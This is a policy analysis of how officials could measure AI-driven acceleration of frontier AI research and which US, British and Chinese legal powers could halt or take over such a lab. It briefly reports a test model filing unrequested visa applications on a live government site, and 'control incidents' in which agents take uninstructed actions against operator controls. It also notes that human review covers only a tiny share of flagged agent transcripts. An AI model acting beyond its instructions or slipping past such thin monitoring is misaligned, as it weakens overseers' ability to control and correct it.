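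The share of tasks AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI removes a share *s* of the time that research used to take and leaves the rest unchanged. The speed multiplier is then 1/(1 − *s*). With *s* at 26 percent, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A multiplier of 6 would require AI to remove 83 percent of the old working time. This calculation ignores any improvement in the quality of ideas, but officials could start by asking the hypothetical company which five-sixths of their former work its researchers no longer do.

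OpenAI measures the change differently. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents (AI systems that work through a series of steps on their own) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But over the previous six months, more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and high-level planning made up very little of their output.

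OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. The Russian technology site iXBT reported its figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. Its researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

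OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If a team's output rises in proportion to its staff or computing power, those answers imply that it works roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast with agents. This estimate is crude, but it is far below 6 times.

### How much faster the research goes

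The best independent measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

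The figure of 1.9 isn't quite a speed multiplier, because staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period METR used for comparison. Attributing "most" of the increase to AI also leaves room for other causes. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra 0.9, it would have raised the pace to about 1.45 times its earlier level.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to treat such estimates as multipliers. Staff who code faster still have to wait for chips, and some of the extra code may not matter. Officials who are told of a multiplier of 6 should immediately ask whether it came from benchmark scores or staff estimates.

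Outsiders could not have found the acceleration from released models. METR used scores for several models that Anthropic had not released, including three whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

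Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to say by how much. Officials with legal access could read what Anthropic removed, but if they based a takeover on that secret evidence, the public could not check their reasons.

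Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the prospectus for its planned stock market listing told investors that the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A prospectus deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements, though lawyers also list many risks in prospectuses that may never materialize.

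A government watching several companies would want one metric for all of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower scores are better. To calculate it, testers take the probability that the model gave to each actual next piece of text, average the negative logarithms, and raise *e* to that average. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that scores depend on how each company splits text into pieces and that the metric covers only the first phase of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, so a trigger that used perplexity alone would have missed the almost three years of progress between them.

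### What would reach the government, and when

The voluntary arrangement of June 2026 lets the government examine models 30 days before release, so it provides no warning about a model that the company keeps for its own research. The office that tests models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. That might get a warning to the president sooner, but it would also make the finding easier to dismiss as political.

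President Trump called the companies' voluntary September agreement, the White House accord, "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members, so it at least includes people who could act on a warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

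Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research, is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force will also consider whether the law should require such reports. MeriTalk quotes Clayton as wanting a dialogue "candid and comprehensive, so that each step we make, the government is informed", which would cover more than accidents. But the reporting system is for things that go wrong, and an intelligence explosion could begin while everything at the company works as its managers intend.

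The same gap appears in the guidance that three federal agencies published on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the guidance's definition of a "control incident", in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A model that triples the speed of research its managers assigned would not qualify. Michael's system would need a separate duty to report changes in pace, such as a doubling of the multiplier or of the share of work that AI leads.

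Officials may hear about an incident late. A model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October, about five months after the first filings. If research runs at 6 times its ordinary speed, five months is enough for two and a half years of ordinary research. The task force has since told developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

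People stationed inside the companies could notice a change in pace sooner. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of this, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. These evaluators would still rely on the company's software to choose what they read. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time, and its monitoring system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, but people saw only about 50 of them. To warn the government, evaluators would also need permission to give officials what the company redacts for everyone else.

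### How fast it could go

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on the strength of the feedback between better models and faster research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists that two of them summarized in July for METR (2026), examines whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration on its own. The economists know least about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

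Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company takes six months to develop one generation of models and 90 percent as long for each later generation as for the one before. Ten generations would then take a little over three years, which would give a government time to pass a law. If each generation instead took half as long as the one before, all ten would fit into a year, and the last five would take under two weeks in total. No real company could keep halving the time, because training runs and experiments take a minimum amount of time on any given number of chips.

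The economists list several things that could end the acceleration early, including shortages of data and of computing power for training, running models or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their own numerical estimates very loose. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks when it examined Anthropic in the autumn, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

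The most alarming estimate is Cotra's, a simple extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Cotra calls it naive because it assumes that the feedback will keep working as it has so far. It also starts from a single company's scores over one year, and the upper end of the confidence interval is nearly twice the lower end.

Sceptics also have evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with how AI performs in daily work at OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index also supports the sceptics. Since August 2025 it has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's estimate of progress since late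 2024 (16.4 points a year against 14). Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his findings and METR's could both be correct, but for different companies.

Epoch AI adds a reason to expect uneven progress. It found a clear acceleration around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, but its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Companies can train models well on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. A decision about which research idea deserves a month of computing power is much harder to check, and at OpenAI people still make most of these decisions. If AI improves slowly at making them, the multiplier could level off once AI writes nearly all the code.

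### What a delay costs

The table shows how much progress a company would make while a government deliberated, measured in months of progress without AI help. The figures are illustrative, and each is the delay in months multiplied by the speed multiplier, which is held constant.

| Speed multiplier | One week | Four weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 months | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |
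| 10 | 2.3 months | 9.2 months | 18.4 months |
| 30 | 6.9 months | 27.6 months | 55.2 months |

At a multiplier of 2, which is close to what METR measured, a government that took eight weeks to decide would face a model less than four months more advanced, which ordinary administration can handle. At 10, the same eight weeks would bring a year and a half of progress at the normal pace, so a briefing from the first week would describe an obsolete model. At 30, they would bring more than four and a half years of progress, and even a one-week delay would bring more than half a year.

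The company makes more progress during the delay if its multiplier is rising. If the hypothetical company's multiplier kept doubling every three months, as it did over the summer, eight weeks would bring nearly 14 months of ordinary progress, compared with 11 if the multiplier stayed constant.

Checking the claim also takes time. At a multiplier of 6, the company would make 15 months of ordinary progress during an investigation as long as METR's 11 weeks. Benchmarks also lag, because they show a faster pace only after the company has trained a better model. Records of how long agents run, which tasks they complete and how often people step in would change sooner, though they provide less evidence about the results.

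Restricting a single model may gain less time than officials expect. In the week after OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, the computing power devoted to models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Those models were presumably less useful to researchers, but a halt meant to gain time would have to cover them too.

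### A false alarm or a late decision

A needless takeover could drive away staff, frighten investors and alarm China. A late takeover could leave the government in charge of a model it doesn't understand, after a thief has copied the weights or the company has lost control of its own systems. In decision theory, if a needless takeover does harm *F* and a failure to act does harm *L*, acting is better once the probability of a real emergency exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). If failing to act would be nine times as harmful as a needless takeover, the threshold is 10 percent.

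The rule assumes that acting would prevent the harm, which is doubtful for a seizure because it could lead to war or abuse of power. The rule also sets a different threshold for each measure. Inspecting a company that turns out to be progressing normally does little damage, so a small probability of the harm is enough to justify it. A mistaken seizure does a great deal of damage, and the government may be unable to undo it if the researchers have left.

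Recent forecasts have erred in both directions, so they don't give officials a reason to assume that AI progress will consistently be faster or slower than predicted. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Naam finds that forecasts of how long a task AI can handle in real work were too high. Companies also have conflicting incentives, since reporting a large speed-up may attract investors while reporting a small one keeps the government away.

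How much officials check before acting should depend on the multiplier. At 2, the company would make less than two months of ordinary progress during four weeks of careful testing, and acting before the results are in would be reckless. At 30, it would make more than two years of progress in the same four weeks, so officials would have to stop or slow the research while they check. The choice is harder around 6 or 10, because testing would still allow several months of progress and the estimate of the multiplier may be wrong by a factor of two or more. A short halt to the research would then be easier to defend than either a seizure or another month of deliberation, provided that the government could lift it quickly if the claim proved false.

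Officials could check faster by agreeing in advance on which tests to run, which records to share and with whom. Evaluators already working inside a company would know its normal pace and could repeat a measurement much faster than newcomers could make their first. At the hypothetical company, these evaluators would have had three months to test the multiplier of 3 before it reached 6.

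## Choosing the degree of control and the legal power for it

If the company refuses a short halt, the government needs legal authority to impose one, and Congress has never passed a law written for stopping AI research. President Trump said in September 2026 that the government could already rein in dangerous AI with the Defense Production Act and other national security laws, but experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on a frontier model (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Congress wrote the older ones to get more output from mines and munitions plants. Officials facing an intelligence explosion may want less output, or the same output under different management, and the older laws are often poorly suited to those aims.

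The lightest power is the power to demand information. Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when they need these to administer the Act. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that President Biden's 2023 reporting rules, since rescinded, relied on Title VII. Officials could serve such a demand on the hypothetical company within days of the chief executive's visit, once they had defined the purpose of the inquiry and confirmed that no agency already held the data. They could then check the multiplier of 6 but could not change anything the company was doing.

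### Switching a model off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter ordered the company to suspend all access to them by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

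The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under a 2018 export control law. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. A company has strong reasons to comply before challenging a letter, because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

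How far the power reaches depends on what the government treats as the export. The weights are the easiest case because they are themselves technology. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only the company's foreign staff. The government could also try to control particular outputs, such as working attack code, by treating them as information needed to develop or use controlled software. Its weakest claim would be that any remote use of the model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software running on American servers, and in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only as prevention, by arguing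 that the model's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous outputs.

The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the reported way around Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A court might have had to decide whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

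A few days before lifting the export controls, the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 on a limited basis, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. This was 18 days after the letter imposing the controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and users began to regain access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The order thus took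 effect in an evening and gave the government enough bargaining power to obtain concessions in under three weeks.

The order gave officials no say over what Anthropic trained next, how it used its chips or whom it employed. It could only cut off access to the models, and how much access it cut off depended on how the company ran its business. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans and kept its American researchers working on both models.

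An export-control letter would affect the hypothetical company much less. Its model is unreleased and has no customers, so the letter would reach only foreign staff and any copies of the weights abroad. Rozenshtein warns that barring such staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem the government is worried about. When a model writes nearly all the code and runs the experiments, American supervisors could probably keep the research going at close to its old pace, with fewer people checking it. Export law provides no clear basis for ordering an American company to stop a training run conducted in the United States by American staff. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would provide one, but it is still a bill.

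### Compelling the company to supply

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in January Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Rozenshtein, writing on 25 February, interpreted the threat as referring to Title I of the Act, which contains its main powers of compulsion.

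Title I lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of all its other work. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. An AI company would have to serve the government first, but with the same product that everyone else buys. The president may also require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The allocation power is largely untested. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since Korea.

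The main legal question is whether the government is asking for something the company already makes. Some agencies have long claimed they can force a company to accept orders for products it doesn't ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly and did not. Commerce Department regulations partly support him. They let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of claims to large powers based on vague wording, and recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

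It is unclear whether Claude without the contractual limits counts as a different product. The government could argue that it wants the same model with the same weights and objects only to the terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of what it sells and that it offers Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is overwhelming, but that the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government.

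Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a model with its safeguards trained out looks like a new product. The government could argue that retraining counts as developing a critical technology item, which the Defense Production Act includes in its definition of "services." Against this, Rozenshtein cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the FBI was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to give. But the FBI had relied on an old procedural statute, so the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's decisions about how its model behaves are speech that the First Amendment protects.

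A company that wanted to resist would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary order, which it might get within days. The maximum penalty under the Act itself is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is small for a firm of this size, though an executive would take the prison term seriously. Baker observes that an agency can sometimes get its way because it might have the power. That did not work on Anthropic. Rozenshtein found the Pentagon's description of the company as a supply chain risk hard to reconcile with the claim that its technology was too important to do without.

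At the hypothetical company, an order for priority access would help very little. The company doesn't supply the model that matters to anyone, so it would have grounds to refuse the order until the Commerce Department overrode the refusal. The department's rules ordinarily give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's rating, and much less in an emergency. At a multiplier of 6, the company would do about four months of ordinary research in 15 working days.

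Allocation could do more. If the president can decide how a company divides its services and facilities, he could assign most of its computing power to defence work, such as testing the new model for dangerous behaviour. That would have the effect of a stop order, because too little would remain to train a successor. A court might find this an odd use of a law meant to increase supply, and the Act limits controls on the general civilian market to scarce materials essential to defence. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would cap such market controls at a year, with one extension of up to 180 days, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. That is still far longer than this emergency requires. In the meantime, the company's managers would carry out the allocation themselves, and officials without their own engineers could not easily tell whether the managers were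 complying diligently or slowly.

### The expiry date of 11 December

The Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress keeps extending it, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed that date to 11 December, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the version both chambers passed included the extension. Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

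Congress had not renewed the Act again by 4 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes negotiations over another stopgap budget, which would last until late March. Democrats want it to restrict money for offensive operations against Iran. The White House has asked for funding through 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A stopgap bill extended the Act in September, and another could do so again. But the main dispute over the new bill is unrelated to AI, and the government's most useful power over AI companies could lapse as a side effect.

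If the Act lapsed, Title I and most of Title VII would end, and officials would lose both the power to compel supply and the power to inspect. The Act previously expired in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush delegated powers under older procurement laws to keep military orders moving. The government's remaining power to seize a plant also comes from those older laws.

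### Seizing plants and data centres

Title II of the Defense Production Act once let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities that national defence needed immediately, after he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. Chips, servers and data centres would have fitted these categories fairly well. Congress let Title II expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009 (Press, 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*). A president who claimed to find the same power elsewhere in the Act would have to explain why Congress repealed it.

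Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act is still in force, although the draft ended in 1973. It lets the president place an order with anyone who operates a plant, mine or other facility, for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Energy Department. If the company refuses the order, fails to give it precedence or doesn't deliver, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it to produce what the government needs. The owner receives fair and just compensation. Section 18 comes closer than any other current statute to allowing seizure without a war, and officials could in principle use it within days of a refusal.

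It would still be hard to apply to the hypothetical company. A data centre is probably a "facility", but it is much less certain that model weights are "articles or materials". In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect*, a trade case, that "articles" in the Tariff Act meant physical things and did not cover data sent over the internet. The case concerned another statute, but the company's lawyers would cite it. The government could avoid the problem by ordering the model on physical drives, if Congress had authorized buying it in that form for the military.

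The right of seizure also depends on the company refusing an order. A company that accepts the order and delivers a working military version of its model gives the president no ground for seizure, even if its other research continues. The statute also covers only a company's own facilities. If the company rents its computing power, officials would have to place a separate order with the cloud provider, which might be willing to fill it. Finally, the statute lets the government operate seized facilities for production. Taking them to keep the machines idle, or to spend three months checking whether a model is safe, would stretch the text.

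The Pentagon has a similar power under a provision formerly numbered 10 U.S.C. 2538. In time of war, or when war is imminent, the president may order necessary products from a manufacturer through the secretary of defence. If the owner refuses, the president may take over a plant that makes arms or other necessary military supplies, or that could readily be converted to make them. This wording is a little broader, since "necessary supplies" need not be weapons, but it has the same weaknesses over data and refusal. An intelligence explosion is not a war, so it would not trigger the power by itself. The administration might argue that the fighting with Iran is a war, but it would then have to explain how an AI company's research relates to that fighting.

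A more ordinary method is available for land. If Congress has authorized the acquisition, the Declaration of Taking Act lets the government become the owner of a site as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the price. The government could acquire a data centre's land and buildings this way, but the machines inside may belong to someone else, and an engineer could copy the weights to another site the same day.

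Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it, with compensation to the owners. In other national emergencies, including a "state of public peril", the president has comparable powers over radio stations only. The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable, so a data centre's outside connections might qualify. Cutting them would stop customers from using the model and make it harder for anyone to send the weights elsewhere, but the chips inside would go on training. To take control of the chips as well, the government would have to argue that a computer doing research is a communications facility, and no court has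 accepted an argument like that.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 could let the president restrict an AI company's dealings quickly, but it does not let him confiscate an American company. Once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he may freeze or forbid dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. Large AI companies have foreign investors, and Chinese theft of weights could be the foreign threat. An order could take effect overnight and forbid a company to transfer its weights, or even to pay its bills. The power to confiscate is far narrower. It requires that the United States be engaged in armed hostilities or have been attacked by foreigners, and it covers only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that took part or helped. Even if the conflict with Iran meets the first requirement,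 an American company's property is not foreign and so is not covered. The Act also exempts information and informational materials from several of its powers, and a company would certainly argue that weights are information. The Supreme Court has already rejected one expansive reading of the Act, when it struck down the tariffs that Trump had based on it.

The government would most need a working organization, with its weights, staff and rented machines under one command, and none of these laws provides that. Section 18 might let the government take a building. Combined with an export-control letter and an allocation order, it might stop most of the research for a few weeks while lawyers argued about each part separately. That could be enough if officials wanted only a pause, but it would be a poor basis for running the company.

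### Buying in, or changing who is in charge

The government has found it easier to buy stakes in companies than to seize them. Since mid-2025 the Pentagon has announced a 15 percent stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and a $1 billion stake in the missile business of L3Harris. Press argues that these purchases are probably unlawful. The Defense Production Act does not mention shares. Its Title III permits purchases of an "industrial resource", defined as materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment, and shares would fit that definition only if raising capital counted as a service. The president must also certify a shortfall that industry cannot fix in time, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million unless the president waives that requirement. The White House asked Congress for clear authority to buy shares and did not get it.

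The stakes remain in place because the companies wanted the money and hardly anyone else can sue, although Press thinks a competitor for a defence contract now might be able to. None of these laws would force an unwilling company to sell. Even if one did, a minority holding without a board seat would not let officials stop a training run.

Conservatorship would come much closer to the purpose, because the company would keep its contracts, payroll and passwords while someone new gave the instructions. American law provides for this with failing banks and with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it has nothing similar for a solvent technology company. Congress created the power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only about five weeks before the government used it in 2008.

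A new Act would have to define the finding that starts the process and name who makes it, preferably someone other than the person who will run the company. It would need to give the conservator authority over the weights wherever they are stored, keep cloud contracts in force even if they let the provider terminate on a change of control, and protect staff who follow the conservator's instructions. It would also have to provide for payment, set an end date, specify how quickly a court may review the decision, and limit the conservator's reach within a larger group such as Alphabet. Full ownership would require most of the same provisions, plus a transfer of shares or assets and money to pay for them.

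Two proposals in Congress mention nationalization as something to plan for, but neither would authorize it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying advanced models outside it. The programme would also draft options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review finds the same phrase in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and treats it as an early sign of contingency planning. Another provision of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could matter sooner. It would require developers to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, so the state could hold a copy of the weights without seizing anything. The bill would give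 the department about a year to propose a permanent system of oversight, but an official dealing with a fast-moving company would want that proposal ready in advance.

Both will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers by wide margins. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), they have promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts and investments under Trump, who will still be president and able to veto bills. To pass a conservatorship law, Democrats would therefore have to either give a president they distrust command of the most capable AI in the country or override his veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The most likely compromise is a power with many conditions, such as a short time limit, an independent conservator, rapid court review and regular reports to Congress. These would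 make the law safer but slower to negotiate. Democrats who favour public ownership or a ban on superintelligence might agree more easily with Republican sceptics like Hawley on a power to stop research than on a power to run it.

Congress could use the annual defence bill to grant the legal power before January. Press says the Senate version would give the Pentagon limited authority to buy shares through one office. It also says the Senate has enacted the bill, but Legal 500 reports that it has passed only in committee. Negotiators could add emergency powers over AI companies to the compromise text, but they were already struggling with defence spending and Iran.

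Speed is the other difficulty. The September stopgap had the support of 90 senators and 370 members of the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, but still took 25 days to go from the Senate vote on 8 August to the president's signature, with a summer recess in between. At a multiplier of 6, the company would do about five months of ordinary research in that time. Congress can move faster when it is frightened, but it would have to write an unfamiliar kind of law while the company and its rivals lobbied it.

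### The American powers compared

| Measure | Legal basis | What officials could do | How soon | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand records and testimony, enter premises | Days | Changes nothing at the company; lapses on 11 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Export-control letter | Export Administration Regulations | Bar foreigners from a model or its weights | Hours | Doesn't reach research by Americans at home |
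| Priority order | Defense Production Act, Title I | Get existing products first | Days to three weeks | An unreleased model is not an existing product; same expiry date |
| Allocation | Defense Production Act, Title I | Assign computing power to defence work | Days, if the company obeys | Hardly used since the Korean War; managers stay in charge; same expiry date |
| Seizure after a refused order | Selective Service Act, section 18 | Occupy and run a plant or data centre | Days after refusal | Needs a refusal and a military order; weights may not count as articles |
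| Wartime plant seizure | Former 10 U.S.C. 2538 | Occupy and run a plant for military supplies | Days after refusal | Needs war or imminent war |
| Control of communications | Communications Act, section 706 | Close or control cable connections | Hours after proclamation | Needs a threat of war; training continues inside |
| Freeze on dealings | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transfers and payments | Hours | Needs a foreign threat and interest; cannot confiscate an American company |
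| Share purchase | Disputed | Acquire a stake by agreement | Weeks | Needs a willing seller; gives little control |
| Conservatorship or ownership | New Act of Congress | Replace the company's management | Weeks or months to pass | Doesn't exist |

An administration in a hurry would probably use several of the powers in the table at once. It could send an inspection demand and an export-control letter on the same evening, then an allocation order for the chips. The company might accept these measures for a few weeks to avoid something worse, as Anthropic accepted security commitments in June. Its consent would be more useful to the administration than any of the statutes.

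### Britain and China

British ministers have broader emergency powers on paper than the American president. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, and forbid specified activities. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. An emergency must have occurred or be about to occur, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or come from war or terrorism that threatens national security. A company whose models are improving quickly has not yet damaged anyone, so ministers would have to persuade a court that harm was imminent and that existing law was too slow. Breaking the regulations carries at most three months in prison. The National Security and Investment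 Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals involving AI companies, but only when control changes or assets are transferred. Parliament can also pass a new law within a day, as it did for British Steel in April 2025. Geography limits these powers in practice. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group, and a British order could reach its offices and staff far more easily than weights and chips in American data centres.

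Beijing can already steer its companies through model registration, access to computing power, cybersecurity reviews and Party channels, so it has less need for a single emergency statute. Officials can use several of these methods without publishing a reason. State investors also hold small "golden shares" in some technology businesses, including a 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary that came with a board seat. If those methods failed, the state could requisition civilian resources under the National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010. The Cairo Review points out that China's official formula for military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable", gives the state final authority without requiring state ownership of laboratories, and that a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. A Chinese order to halt a training run would probably arrive faster than an American one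 and face no lawsuit, but foreign governments would find it much harder to learn whether the order had been issued or obeyed.

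## Surviving the court challenge

An American company that refused to cooperate could ask a judge on the first night to block the takeover. The steel companies did this in 1952, and their case, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company v. Sawyer*, is still the leading decision on whether a president may seize private industry.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April. President Truman believed a strike would leave the troops short of weapons, so on the evening of 8 April he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills, where Sawyer made the companies' presidents his operating managers and they obeyed under protest. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again on 21 April, but Congress took no action.

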